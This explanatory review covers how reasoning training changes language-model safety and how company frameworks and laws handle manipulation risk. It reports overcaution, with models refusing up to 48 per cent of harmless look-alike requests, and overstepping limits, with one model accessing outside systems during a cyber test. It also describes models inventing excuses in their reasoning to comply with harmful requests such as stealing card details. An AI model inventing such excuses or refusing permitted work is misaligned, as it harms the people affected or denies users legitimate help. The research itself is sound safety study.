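| | Before training | Mathematics reward only | With the safety term |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious approach used | 50% | 12% | 73% |
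| Mathematics problems solved | 50% | 58% | 45% |
| Harmful requests refused | 65% | 42% | 79% |

The safety term raises refusals above their original level, but the model solves fewer problems than it did before any training because its only safe approach is worse at mathematics.

Cho and colleagues prove that training leaves safety unchanged if an approach's chance of success is unrelated to how safe it is. In the example, this would require both approaches to solve equally many problems. Their formula also treats each prompt separately, so a reward that is always zero on harmful requests would not change the responses to them. The example instead assumes that a model carries its approach over from mathematics to everything else. This is possible because the model uses the same parameters for all prompts, but only measurements can show how much carries over.

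### DeepSeek-R1 and the models made from it

Much of the early evidence comes from DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model released in January 2025, and from smaller "distilled" models that DeepSeek made by training existing open-weight models on R1's written reasoning. *Large Reasoning Models Learn Better Alignment from Flawed Thinking* (Peng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports that the smallest distilled model responded safely to 14 per cent of the 313 harmful requests in the StrongReject test set, and one with 32 billion parameters to 72 per cent. *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports that the 8-billion-parameter distilled model complied with 44 per cent of a different set of 288 requests.

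A reasoning model's low safety score does not by itself show that reasoning training made the model less safe. *Beyond SFT* (Jia, Baracaldo and Liu, 2025) compared DeepSeek's 7-billion-parameter distilled model with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a chat model of the same size and architecture. On questions about deception, the reasoning model scored 0.35 for safety and the chat model 0.91. But DeepSeek built its model from a mathematics version of Qwen2.5, not from the chat model. Cho and colleagues found that this mathematics version gave harmful answers to 63 per cent of their largest set of requests, compared with 14 per cent for the chat model. Much of the safety gap therefore probably existed before the reasoning training.

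In *Self-Jailbreaking*, Yong and Bach (2025) compared reasoning models with the models they were trained from. The original models gave harmful answers to fewer than 5 per cent of StrongReject's requests, while the reasoning models did so for between 60 and 95 per cent. The reasoning training data covered mathematics, science and code and contained nothing harmful. Yong and Bach set a low threshold for harm, 2 on a scale from 1 to 5, so the rates for both groups include partial help.

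In 20 to 60 per cent of the harmful cases, the models' reasoning included an excuse that the user had not offered. When asked how to steal customers' credit card details, for example, one model supposed that the user might be a security professional testing a shop's defences. Yong and Bach tested whether such sentences matter by having the model rewrite each one until the excuse was gone. An internal measure of compliance rose by 3.1 and a measure of perceived harm fell by 2.9 after the original sentences, but both hardly changed after the rewritten ones.

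The models could still recognise harm. When Yong and Bach asked them to label the same requests as safe or unsafe, they were right 95 to 99 per cent of the time. *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable* supports this with a classifier that reads a model's internal activity. After each of 15 separate runs fine-tuning a distilled R1 model on harmless data, the classifier separated harmful from harmless requests as well as before. The connection between recognising a harmful request and refusing it seems to weaken instead, which would explain why a small amount of safety training can restore so much of the refusal behaviour.

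### Imitation may do more damage than reinforcement

Cho and colleagues got more reassuring results for reinforcement learning. They tested models on 1,418 requests about hate speech, physical danger and other harms, before and after reasoning training. Fine-tuning on written examples of reasoning raised the share of harmful answers by 25 percentage points (95 per cent interval 22.7 to 26.7). Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards lowered it by 3 points (2.3 to 4.1).

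Not every model shared in that small average improvement. After reinforcement learning, the share of harmful responses on the largest set of requests fell substantially only for models that began with little safety training, from 63 per cent to 53 in one case and 38 in another. It rose from 14 to 17 per cent for a 7-billion-parameter chat model and from 10 to 16 per cent for a 32-billion-parameter one. Imitation did far more damage, raising the same 32-billion-parameter model's share to 28 per cent with one set of examples and 50 with another.

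Two of the model families that Yong and Bach tested had gone through reinforcement learning without imitation, and these also began to comply with harmful requests. One of them, Nvidia's Nemotron, had trained for an unusually long time, while Cho and colleagues stopped training early. That difference may explain why the two studies' results conflict, but neither study tested the effect of training length separately.

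Evidence from OLMo 3, a family of open models, also points to imitation. *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (Latif, Dailey and colleagues, 2026) tested two branches trained from the same model, one leading to an ordinary chat model and the other to a reasoning model. After the imitation stage, the unsafe rate on the SORRY-Bench test was 3.0 per cent for the chat branch and 8.9 per cent for the reasoning branch. After reinforcement learning, the final stage, the gap narrowed, with rates of 3.9 and 7.6 per cent. Both branches were much safer than the starting model, which had a rate of 39 per cent. However, the branches used different training data, so reasoning may not be the reason for the gap.

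### When more thinking helps and when it hurts

Comparing the same model with thinking switched on and off avoids differences in training. Latif and colleagues did this with four sizes of Qwen3 and judged the final answers.

| Parameters | Unsafe with thinking off | Unsafe with thinking on |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 47.1% | 52.8% |
| 1.7 billion | 31.7% | 40.8% |
| 4 billion | 16.4% | 18.9% |
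| 8 billion | 18.3% | 20.0% |

The rate rose at every size, though the increase for the largest model could be due to chance. When the researchers also counted harmful material in the models' thinking, the increases were 5 to 13 percentage points, and all were unlikely to be due to chance. This matters most for open-weight models, where users can read the thinking. Jia and colleagues saw the same pattern in the 8-billion-parameter version, whose safety score on deception fell from 0.90 without thinking to 0.71 with it.

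Latif and colleagues say that more reasoning made every model family they compared less safe. Their evidence covers small open models, but Gemini 3 Pro argued for extreme harms much less often at its high reasoning setting than at its low one.

The content of a model's learned reasoning probably matters more than its length. In *THINKSAFE*, Lee, Park and colleagues (2026) trained distilled R1 models on refusals with and without the reasoning that led to them. Removing the reasoning worsened a combined score for harmful answers and unnecessary refusals, from 29 to 44 per cent in a 7-billion-parameter model and from 19 to 34 per cent in an 8-billion-parameter one. The smallest Qwen3 model did slightly better without the reasoning, so the benefit is not universal.

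### Reasoning over written policies

OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024) describes a four-step method, developed for the o-series models, that uses reasoning to make refusals more reliable. The method teaches a model the text of safety policies and how to reason about them before answering.

1. The developer writes policies that say which requests to refuse, which to answer and how.
2. A reasoning model receives requests together with the relevant policy and writes out reasoning that applies it, followed by an answer.
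3. The developer trains the new model to reproduce the reasoning and answers without seeing the policy, so that it has to learn the contents.
4. In reinforcement learning, a judge model scores new answers against the policy. As BlueDot Impact, which runs courses on AI safety, points out, the judge takes the place of human raters.

Leaving the policy out in the third step saves time when people use the model. *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains* (2026) explains that a model given the full policy in every prompt responds more slowly and may still miss the relevant passage. The paper reproduces the method on open models and finds that larger teacher models write safer examples. Some unsafe behaviour remains, however, and the paper traces it to the model as it was before this training.

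The Decoder reports that in OpenAI's tests, o1 did better than GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro at rejecting harmful requests while allowing appropriate ones. This is good evidence that a reasoning model can be safer than models that do not reason, but weaker evidence for the method itself, since the models differed in many other ways.

### Fine-tuning on examples of safe reasoning

A cheaper version keeps only the imitation stage. *STAR-1* (2025) started from 41,000 harmful instructions in eight categories and paired each with a policy for its category. A large reasoning model wrote the reasoning and answers, and a judge model helped select the best 1,000 examples. Training then minimises the usual imitation loss,

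$$L=-\log p_\theta(\text{reasoning},\text{answer}\mid\text{request})$$

which falls as the model assigns more probability to the example.

In tests by Jia and colleagues, safety training on examples written by DeepSeek-R1 raised the refusal rate of a 7-billion-parameter model distilled from it from 26 to 59 per cent on AIR-Bench, a test based on laws and company policies. Accuracy on difficult science questions fell from 49.2 to 47.5 per cent, while mathematics scores hardly changed. The same data had much less effect on an IBM model with a different architecture, perhaps because the examples were better suited to models derived from DeepSeek-R1.

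Training on poor examples can make a model less safe. Two separate studies found this with the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 after it was trained on SafeChain, another set of reasoning examples written by DeepSeek-R1. Jia and colleagues saw its safety score drop from 0.73 to 0.49, and Lee and colleagues saw its rate of harmful answers on StrongReject rise from 4 to 39 per cent.

The timing of safety training may matter too. Yong and Bach mixed safety examples into the reasoning data from the start instead of adding them afterwards. A model trained on 50 STAR-1 examples and 1,000 science and mathematics problems refused more than 95 per cent of harmful requests and kept its reasoning scores. About 37 per cent of its safe responses still contained excuses in the thinking content, but these no longer led to harmful answers.

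### Rewarding safety and correct answers together

Reinforcement learning can include a safety term like the one in the invented example. Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SAVeR²*, use four terms for harmful requests:

$$R=R_{\text{reasoning}}+\alpha_1R_{\text{harmless}}+\alpha_2R_{\text{consistent}}+\alpha_3R_{\text{useful}}$$

A model earns rewards for examining whether the request is safe, keeping harmful content out of both its thinking and its answer, giving an answer that matches its reasoning, and offering a constructive alternative. GPT-4o assigns the scores, and each α is 1 by default. Mathematics and code problems in the same training run still use their ordinary rewards.

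The two goals can pull the parameters in opposite directions. Let g_s be the change that would most improve safety and g_r the change that would most improve reasoning. If they conflict, the method removes the part of g_s that works against g_r:

$$\tilde g_s=g_s-\frac{\min(0,\;g_s\cdot g_r)}{\|g_r\|^2}\,g_r$$

Suppose a model has only two parameters, with g_r equal to (1, 0) and g_s equal to (−0.5, 1). Their dot product is −0.5, so the corrected safety change is (0, 1), which leaves the first parameter unchanged. This guarantee holds only for very small steps and for the reasoning problems in the training data.

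After a warm-up on 100 examples and training on about 2,000, the 7-billion-parameter distilled model gave safe responses to over 99 per cent of the requests in StrongReject, up from about 50. Its average score on five tests of mathematics, code and knowledge fell from 65.5 to 64.8. One of the coding scores fell from 39.8 to 33.7, although Sun and colleagues say their method effectively eliminates the loss of reasoning ability.

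This version also refused 48 per cent of harmless requests that looked harmful, up from 5 per cent before training. When such requests were added to the training, with a reward for answering them, the figure fell to 22 per cent, and safe responses on StrongReject fell slightly to 96 per cent.

Jia and colleagues left out the mathematics problems and trained on the STAR-1 prompts, using only a general-purpose reward model to reward responses. The refusal rate on AIR-Bench rose from 26 to 66 per cent, and the score on a hard mathematics competition rose from 46.3 to 49.5. But they did not test harmless requests, and a benchmark that counts refusals as safe cannot be used to distinguish a careful model from one that refuses too much.

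Latif and colleagues used far less data, 15 harmful and 15 harmless requests. At each step, their software makes 30 slightly altered copies of the model, scores them and moves the parameters towards the better ones, while a further term pulls them back towards their starting values. For a harmful request, a judge grades the answer (a) and the thinking content (t) from 1, for no harmful help, to 5:

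$$r=0.75\times\frac{5-a}{4}+0.25\times\frac{5-t}{4}$$

A refusal after fully harmful reasoning therefore scores 0.75 instead of 1. In VibeThinker-3B, a small reasoning model, the unsafe rate fell from 15.4 to 9.9 per cent, and the mathematics score fell from 93.0 to 92.5. The same judge model produced both the training reward and the test results, so some of the gain may reflect that judge's biases.

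### Training a model to recover from bad reasoning

Excuses in a model's reasoning can lead it to a harmful answer, so Peng and colleagues train it to abandon them. They use 1,000 harmful requests, 1,000 harmless requests that look harmful, and 3,000 mathematics problems. For about half of the requests in the first two groups, the model has to continue from flawed reasoning started by another model, which leans towards helping with harmful requests and refusing harmless ones. The reward depends on the final response, so the model has to depart from this reasoning to earn it. Training adjusts only what the model writes after the inserted text.

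On the 8-billion-parameter distilled model, safe responses on StrongReject rose from 57.8 to 99.7 per cent. Ordinary reinforcement learning on the same data did almost as well, at 96.8 per cent. The two methods differed more on harmless requests, where the model gave helpful responses 92 per cent of the time, compared with 78 per cent after ordinary reinforcement learning and 90 per cent before either kind of training. One of its mathematics scores also rose, from 81.0 to 83.6.

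Peng and colleagues also tried starting the model off with safe reasoning, but this worked worse than ordinary training, presumably because the model could earn the reward just by continuing. Starting every safety request with bad reasoning worked worse than doing so for only some of them, because the model got no practice at starting well on its own.

### Safety data that the model writes itself

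Training a model on safety examples from another model can weaken its reasoning. When Lee and colleagues trained a small Qwen3 model on safety data from a distilled R1 model of similar size, the Qwen3 model's average reasoning score dropped by 22.6 percentage points. Their method therefore uses examples generated by the model being trained. A frozen copy of that model responds to harmless requests as usual, but for harmful ones it receives an added instruction that the request is harmful and that it should refuse. A safety classifier discards unsafe responses, and the model trains on the rest with the ordinary imitation loss, without the added instruction.

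The instruction is necessary because a model that usually complies produces few refusals to learn from. A simpler procedure samples five responses and keeps a request only if all five are safe. If half of the model's responses to a request are safe, the request has a 0.5⁵, or about 3 per cent, chance of being kept, so the data consist mostly of requests that the model already handles well. The simpler procedure did not improve the largest Qwen3 model tested.

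With the instruction, the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 gave harmful answers to 9.6 per cent of requests on a test called HarmBench, down from 38.2 per cent. Its average score on reasoning tests rose from 74.5 to 77.2, but it also refused more harmless requests, 2.8 per cent compared with 0.8. Lee and colleagues used versions of the same classifier to filter the training data and to score harmful answers, so the model may partly have learned to satisfy that classifier. The method also needs a model that already has some knowledge of what to refuse. The tests covered only single messages, not conversations.

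### Comparing the safety gain with its cost

The table compares methods on distilled R1 models. Harmful answers are on StrongReject, and all figures are percentages before and after safety training.

| Method and source | Parameters | Harmful answers | Reasoning | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| STAR-1 examples (Lee and colleagues) | 8 billion | 54.0 → 3.5 | 67.7 → 64.5 | 0.4 → 12.0 |
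| Self-written data (Lee and colleagues) | 8 billion | 54.0 → 26.5 | 67.7 → 67.6 | 0.4 → 1.6 |
| Recovery from bad reasoning (Peng and colleagues) | 8 billion | 42.2 → 0.3 | 81.0 → 83.6 | 9.6 → 8.1 |
| Joint rewards (Sun and colleagues) | 7 billion | 49.8 → 0.4 | 65.5 → 64.8 | 4.7 → 47.7 |

These numbers can't reliably rank the methods, because each team used its own judges and reasoning tests, and Peng and colleagues' last column counts unhelpful responses of any kind. Published results for STAR-1 differ widely even on the same 7-billion-parameter model. Lee and colleagues found that the model still gave harmful answers 48 per cent of the time after STAR-1 training, while Sun and colleagues found about 1 per cent. On XSTest, a set of harmless requests that look harmful, Lee and colleagues reported a refusal rate of 2.4 per cent and Sun and colleagues reported 30 per cent. Lee and colleagues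 trained only a small set of added parameters, which may have made the training weaker. If so, the same method can produce a permissive model or an overcautious one, depending on how strongly the developer applies it.

Researchers call the loss of reasoning the "safety tax". Sun and colleagues define it as

$$T=\max\big(0,\;J_{\text{before}}-J_{\text{after}}\big)$$

where J is the model's reasoning score before or after safety training. The invented example had a tax of about 5 points relative to the untrained model. It disappears if the model has a third approach, which checks the request briefly and then solves the problem in full, with 60 per cent success in mathematics and 95 per cent refusal. Suppose the model starts by using this approach 10 per cent of the time and the other two 45 per cent each. The same joint reward then raises problems solved from 51 to 53 per cent and refusals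 from 68 to 88. Safety and reasoning compete only when the model has no approach that is good at both, and the newer methods can be seen as ways of creating one.

The older method of teaching refusals without reasoning fits this account. Lee and colleagues found that it lowered the smallest Qwen3 model's reasoning average from 45.0 to 40.6 and made the model refuse 84 per cent of XSTest's harmless requests. The newer methods usually lower performance only slightly and sometimes improve it, though not every gain is due to the method. On one science test, for example, the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 improved by at least 7 points under all six kinds of safety training, including training on plain refusals.

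Unnecessary refusals have proved harder to avoid than loss of reasoning ability. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) explains that harmful requests and harmless look-alikes affect a model's parameters in similar ways, so training it to refuse one also makes it more likely to refuse the other. For example, asking how to kill a Python process (a running program) resembles asking how to kill a person. In that study, safety training raised two models' scores for resisting harmful requests above 90 per cent but made them refuse more than 20 per cent of the look-alikes. More varied training examples help. *Reasoning Structure Matters for Safety Alignment of Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that increasing its training set from 500 to 3,000 examples nearly eliminated unnecessary refusals without hurting safety or reasoning.

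No training method is best on every count, and determined users can still bypass safeguards. *Beyond Shallow Alignment* (Nguyen, Dras and Naseem, 2026) compared three training methods on three models. No method produced all three of these results: refusals spread widely through the network, no loss of general ability, and safety behaviour that developers could correct with small edits.

### Whether these results apply to persuasion

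Most of the evidence concerns requests that are easy to recognise as harmful. Yong and Bach chose requests that a model should clearly refuse, and the test sets used by Cho and colleagues focus on hate speech, physical danger and abuse. AttaQ does have a deception category, for which Jia and colleagues report scores, and AIR-Bench includes manipulation and defamation among its 314 risks. But most studies report one overall rate, which could improve because a model refuses more requests for help with theft, even if it is no better at refusing to help with propaganda.

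Even the category scores are mixed. In Jia and colleagues' tests, reinforcement learning improved scores in nearly every AIR-Bench category, but fine-tuning on STAR-1 made Qwen3 worse on defamation. A model that refuses one form of request may also comply with another. In Kowal and colleagues' test, GPT-4o refused to help with crimes but often argued for committing them.

Nearly all these methods depend on separating harmful requests from harmless ones, which is also harder to do for persuasion. Someone who asks for a moving essay against a vaccine mandate may be a student preparing for a debate, a campaigner with sincere objections, or an operator of fake accounts. Assuming an honest purpose is usually right when someone asks for a persuasive essay, whereas assuming that a person asking how to steal credit card details is a security tester is usually a poor excuse for answering. Training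 models to rely less on such assumptions could therefore harm honest users more with persuasion than with requests about crime.

The balance also depends on how rare misuse is. Suppose 100 of 10,000 requests for persuasive writing come from people who intend to deceive, and a model refuses 96 per cent of those and 22 per cent of the others, roughly the rates Sun and colleagues achieved on more obvious harms. The model would refuse 96 deceptive requests and about 2,200 honest ones.

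Written policies can require something between full help and refusal. A policy could have the model write one-sided arguments without inventing evidence or posing as a real witness, and a judge could score the finished text for accuracy as well as persuasiveness. This would train the model to follow the kind of accuracy rule that Costello and colleagues put in a prompt, though a text that misleads with true facts could still pass. To test this approach, researchers would need to run paired requests on the same subject, one for an honest argument and one for a deceptive one, before and after reasoning training.

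## Rules that tie capability gains to safety evaluation

Researchers who warn about better reasoning usually ask for safety evaluation too, but they rarely specify when to run it or what should happen if the result is bad. A rule that pairs capability gains with evaluation specifies both in advance. It works in four steps.

1. A developer notices a capability gain, such as the end of a training run or a jump in test scores.
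2. The gain triggers a test for a particular danger.
3. The developer compares the result with a threshold it chose beforehand.
4. The comparison decides whether to release the model as it is, add safeguards first or hold it back.

The rule can fail at any step. If only a jump in mathematics scores triggers the test, the developer may overlook an update that makes a model more persuasive by having it make more claims. Without a threshold set in advance, the developer can decide after the test that any result is acceptable.

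### Google DeepMind's procedure

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) applies such a rule to several dangers, including manipulation. The current version, 3.1, dates from 17 April 2026. It was still the newest in late September, according to *Google raises security to level 2+ for 3 types of dangerous AI* (Rijo, 2026), and the company's October report on Gemini 4 Argon uses its categories.

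The company defines "critical capability levels", at which a model without safeguards could pose a heightened risk of severe harm. After more reasoning training, a model would go through the following steps.

1. When the post-training run ends, staff check whether the new version is materially more capable. They consider its origin, its size, the kinds of input it handles and its scores on general tests.
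2. If it is, and if the gain could undermine the company's reasons for accepting the model's risks, they carry out a full assessment. An entirely new frontier model gets one before its first external release, except for low-risk releases such as those to a few trusted testers.
3. The full assessment relies on early-warning evaluations, which test specific threats. Staff try to give the model the tools and computing time that outside users would probably give it.
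4. They compare the results with an alert threshold, which lies below the critical level.
5. If the model reaches the alert threshold, experts judge how close it is to the critical level and draw up a response plan. If it reaches the critical level itself, an internal body must accept a written argument that the safeguards are sufficient before the company releases it.

The alert threshold allows for progress between assessments. In a simple version, staff would raise an alert whenever

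$$s+g\ge L$$

where s is the model's score now, g is the largest rise they expect before the next full assessment, and L is the critical level. Suppose that L is an odds ratio of 6 and g is 1.5. The alert threshold is then 4.5, and Gemini 3.1 Pro, at 3.6, is below it. If progress speeds up and g rises to 2.5, the threshold falls to 3.5 and the same model triggers an alert. Google DeepMind does allow for such adjustments, but these numbers are invented.

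The first step matters most for reasoning training, because it makes the end of every post-training run a possible trigger. Its weakness is that it relies on general tests. For example, such tests might have shown little after the March 2025 update that made GPT-4o more persuasive, if the cause was the model's tone or its readiness to make claims. Google can also run short versions of the early-warning evaluations at this stage, but does not promise to do so every time.

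Google DeepMind reported that Gemini 3 Pro exceeded its alert threshold for cybersecurity by solving 11 of 12 hard hacking challenges. After this alert, the company tested the model on 13 challenges that were more realistic, each simulating a whole attack. It completed none, so the company concluded that the model was below the critical level. It is hard to imagine an equivalent second test for manipulation, since a more realistic one would mean trying to cause real people serious harm.

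A company can also change the outcome by revising its rules. Gemini 2.5 Deep Think reached the alert threshold for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Gemini 3 Pro did not reach it under a later version of the framework, which Google describes as better calibrated to real-world harm. The revision may well be an improvement, but it makes the two results hard to compare.

### The level for harmful manipulation

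In September 2025, Google added a critical level for manipulation to its safety framework (Flynn, King and Dragan, 2025, *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework*). A model reaches this level if, through its interactions with people, it can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior" in high-stakes settings, and if severe additional harm could reasonably result. Google calls the level exploratory and expects it may change substantially.

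The wording about interaction may leave out a common form of misuse. The Iranian operators who placed nearly 100 articles in real publications used ChatGPT as an editor, and the people who read those articles never interacted with it. A model could be excellent at this kind of editing without coming closer to the critical level.

Google also gives little weight to a model's willingness to manipulate. It judges whether a model is near this level mainly by how effectively the model influences people in experiments. Kowal and colleagues found that Gemini 3 Pro argued for extreme harms far more often than its predecessor, but that alone would not trigger an alert. This is reasonable for a measure of capability, but it means developers need a second threshold for what a model agrees to do.

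Version 3.1 added a lower tier of "tracked" levels for harm that is significant but not severe. It defines one such level for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons and one for models that could evade human oversight, but none for manipulation. A model that helped many small campaigns, none of them catastrophic, might therefore reach no level.

The same version raised the recommended protection against theft of a model's parameters. For manipulation, the recommendation is now Security Level 2+, which is meant to stop insiders and well-resourced criminal groups but not the most capable states. Google argues against costlier measures because harm from manipulation develops slowly and society can defend itself.

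Google DeepMind's report on Gemini 4 Argon has a section on harmful manipulation that includes independent testing, but its section on how well the safeguards against misuse work covers only cyberattacks and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Digital Journal's *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns* (2026) reports that Google at first gave the model only to security experts and selected partners. The concern seems to have been the model's skill at finding security flaws, and no developer appears to have held back a model because it was too persuasive.

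*Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a commentary on the update, welcomes the tracked levels and stronger security but calls the new governance section thin. It also criticises the company for still relying on its own judgement, with little accountability to outsiders.

### Models that are already available elsewhere

When Google decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable, it may take account of other companies' models. If a public model is equally capable and has weaker safeguards, releasing another one probably adds little risk. The relevant quantity is the difference

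$$\Delta=H_{\text{release}}-H_{\text{no release}}$$

where each H is the expected harm in one of the two cases. If every propagandist who would use the new model already has one that is just as good, Δ is close to zero.

The reasoning is sound for a single release but can mislead over a series. Suppose five companies release models one after another, each 3 per cent more persuasive than the best one then available. Each company can truthfully say it added little, yet the last model is 16 per cent more persuasive than the one that preceded the series (1.03⁵ ≈ 1.16).

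Google's definitions partly prevent this. For its critical misuse levels, Google measures a model's additional harm against a world without generative AI, so other companies' releases do not affect whether a model reaches a level. They can affect only whether Google considers it acceptable to release a model that has reached one.

### OpenAI's removal of persuasion

OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework tracked persuasion alongside cybersecurity, weapons and model autonomy. The highest risk level was for a model that could persuade almost anyone to act on a belief against their own interest. In April 2025 the company removed the category. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) explains that the company now tracks only risks that are plausible, measurable, severe, net new, and either instantaneous or irremediable. Biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement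 met these criteria.

OpenAI now handles persuasion instead by setting rules for how its models should behave, restricting the use of its products for political campaigning and lobbying, and investigating misuse, including the influence operations it reports on. These measures mostly apply after release, and none requires a test when a model improves.

The company said that persuasion did not fit its criteria, without going through them one by one. Persuasion is measurable, since several teams have measured it. OpenAI's best argument rests on the last criterion. The attitude changes measured by Hackenburg and colleagues mostly faded within five to ten months, and Costello and colleagues could reverse false beliefs with a second conversation. But some consequences outlast the belief that caused them, as when a parent changes their mind about a vaccine after their child has caught the disease.

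Google and OpenAI seem to agree that manipulation usually does its damage slowly. Google concluded that a model able to manipulate people needs only moderate protection against theft, while OpenAI stopped tracking this ability in its framework.

Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, accepts that many aspects of persuasion need a response from society but argues that OpenAI should still track it. He adds that OpenAI did not even make persuasion a "research category", its term for possible dangers that do not yet meet its criteria. Shyam Krishna of the research organisation RAND Europe told Fortune (2025) that OpenAI might now be treating persuasion as a broader social and regulatory issue. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, welcomed the updated framework overall but criticised it for no longer requiring safety tests of fine-tuned models.

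Adler's point is important for reasoning training, which can change a model's behaviour without a new round of initial training. OpenAI notes that advances in reasoning let it improve models more often, sometimes without major new training runs. In response, it uses a growing set of automated evaluations, which can keep up with frequent updates, alongside slower expert reviews.

OpenAI also allows itself to adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It would first confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment, and check that the adjustment did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It also promises to keep its safeguards more protective than the competitor's. These conditions are stricter than Google's, but OpenAI decides for itself whether it has met them.

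Manipulation has since returned in a separate document, OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which defines risk tiers for harmful manipulation, cyber offence, loss of control, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The European Union's code for advanced models lists the same four risks, so OpenAI probably wrote the document at least partly to comply with the code. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach 'Critical' Cyber Threshold* (2026) reported in August that OpenAI was also preparing a new version of its older framework and had paused its largest planned reinforcement learning run while it strengthened its safeguards. The immediate cause was a model that had accessed outside systems during a cybersecurity test, not a finding about persuasion.

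### Anthropic, Meta and xAI

Anthropic's main safety policy, the Responsible Scaling Policy, has no capability threshold for persuasion. Anthropic instead addresses manipulation through its usage policy, which bans influence operations, and by investigating accounts that break it. This approach resembles OpenAI's after April 2025. *AI Safety Frameworks* (The AI Downside, 2026) reports that the big developers' thresholds mainly concern biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of human control. It also notes that the companies write these rules and grade their own compliance.

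Meta's Frontier AI Framework of February 2025 set thresholds for cybersecurity and for chemical and biological weapons, but not for persuasion. The company has since published a Safety & Preparedness Report for its Muse Spark model. Samadi examines that report alongside others from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google in *How Frontier AI Labs Present Safety Claims*, and judges such documents by whether an outsider can follow the argument from a measured behaviour to a safety claim, a safeguard and the remaining risk.

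xAI's assessment of manipulation is easy to follow, and the evidence behind it is thin. The company relied on MakeMeSay, OpenAI's game of getting another model to say a particular word. Grok 4.20 won 8 per cent of its games against a small model without reasoning, compared with 13 per cent for Grok 4. xAI concluded that, because the game is simple and Grok did badly at it, the model's persuasive ability posed no significant risk.

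Grok 4 also did badly at the game, but it was highly effective at promoting conspiracy theories to participants in Costello and colleagues' experiment. A model can therefore score low on the game and still have a large effect on people.

Another result in the same document may be more relevant to misuse. When the operator's instructions encouraged misuse, Grok 4.20 cooperated in 32 per cent of cases, twice as often as Grok 4. xAI attributes the increase to the model's improved ability to follow such instructions. OpenAI's researchers warned of the same problem when they introduced InstructGPT.

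### What the law requires

The European Union's AI Act has the most direct rule on evaluation. It requires developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" to evaluate those models and reduce the risks. The Act presumes that a model has such risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, explains how to comply.

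The Code lists harmful manipulation as one of four risks that every signatory must assess. It describes this as strategically distorting the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or important decision-makers through persuasion, deception or personalised targeting. Signatories must define risk tiers, evaluate a model before putting it on the market, and report to the EU's AI Office. They must also update their report if something, such as further post-training, materially undermines their reasons for accepting the risk. A reasoning upgrade can therefore create a legal duty to reassess the risk. Google uses almost the same wording in its framework.

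The Code is voluntary, but a developer that does not sign must show in another way that it complies with the Act. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic signed. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, which contains the rules on manipulation. Meta declined to sign.

Article 5 of the AI Act instead bans certain uses outright. Since February 2025, it has prohibited AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's behaviour. The ban applies only if the technique appreciably impairs people's ability to make an informed decision, leads them to a decision they would not otherwise have made, and causes or is reasonably likely to cause significant harm. A separate ban covers exploiting weaknesses due to age, disability or poverty. Someone whose chatbot cited invented trials to frighten parents out of vaccinating their children could violate the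 ban on manipulation. But a regulator would have to establish the distortion and the likely harm, and Article 5 does not require any testing before release.

The main US state laws on advanced models concentrate on dangers other than misinformation and manipulation. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish and follow a safety framework, and to publish a report when they release a new or substantially modified frontier model. But the framework has to cover only catastrophic risks, meaning a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion in damage. The incident must also involve weapons of mass destruction, a model that escapes its developer's control, or a cyberattack or serious crime that a model commits without meaningful human oversight. A campaign that slowly lowers vaccination rates would not qualify,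 however many people it harmed. New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, also concentrates on catastrophic harm.

Texas has a narrower rule on manipulation, which forbids developing or deploying an AI system with the intent to encourage people to harm themselves, harm others or commit crimes. Many states also restrict deceptive AI-made images and recordings in election campaigns. These laws punish particular uses and do not require developers to measure how persuasive their models are.

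*Google unveils a new AI model but is in no hurry to release it to the public* (Ginzburg, 2026, in Hebrew) reports that President Trump convened the heads of AI companies in late September 2026 to sign a joint safety agreement. In November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for binding rules in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. His outline for a law includes compulsory risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators based inside the companies, and government power to block risky training. Developers would also wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

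Under such a law, developers would no longer decide alone what result is acceptable. The law would cover persuasion only if legislators listed it among the risks to assess. If they copied California's definition of catastrophe, compulsory testing could still fail to address the warning about misinformation.

### Researchers who publish training methods

Most of the papers that carry this warning come from researchers who publish a method and sometimes a small trained model. Company frameworks do not cover them, and the legal thresholds are far out of reach. By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six operations per parameter for each token, so training a seven-billion-parameter model on a billion tokens takes

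$$6\times(7\times10^{9})\times10^{9}\approx4\times10^{19}$$

operations. That is less than a hundred-thousandth of the EU's 10²⁵. Someone who modifies a larger model usually takes on the original developer's duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute, under the European Commission's guidelines. Reasoning training in a university laboratory rarely comes close.

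The main rule for these researchers is the NeurIPS conference checklist. Authors answer yes, no or NA to whether their paper discusses the work's potential positive and negative effects on society. According to the guidance, NA means the work has no societal impact. Authors who answer no or NA should explain why. Another question covers safeguards for released data or models with a high risk of misuse.

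Under the guidance, a paper that improves the quality of generative models may reasonably mention disinformation, while a paper on a generic algorithm for training neural networks need not. A method for better reasoning could fit either case, because it is often a small mathematical change to a training algorithm but is meant to make language models more capable. This may be why Phan and colleagues listed dangers, while *Chain of Execution Supervision Promotes General Reasoning in Large Language Models* has only "NA".

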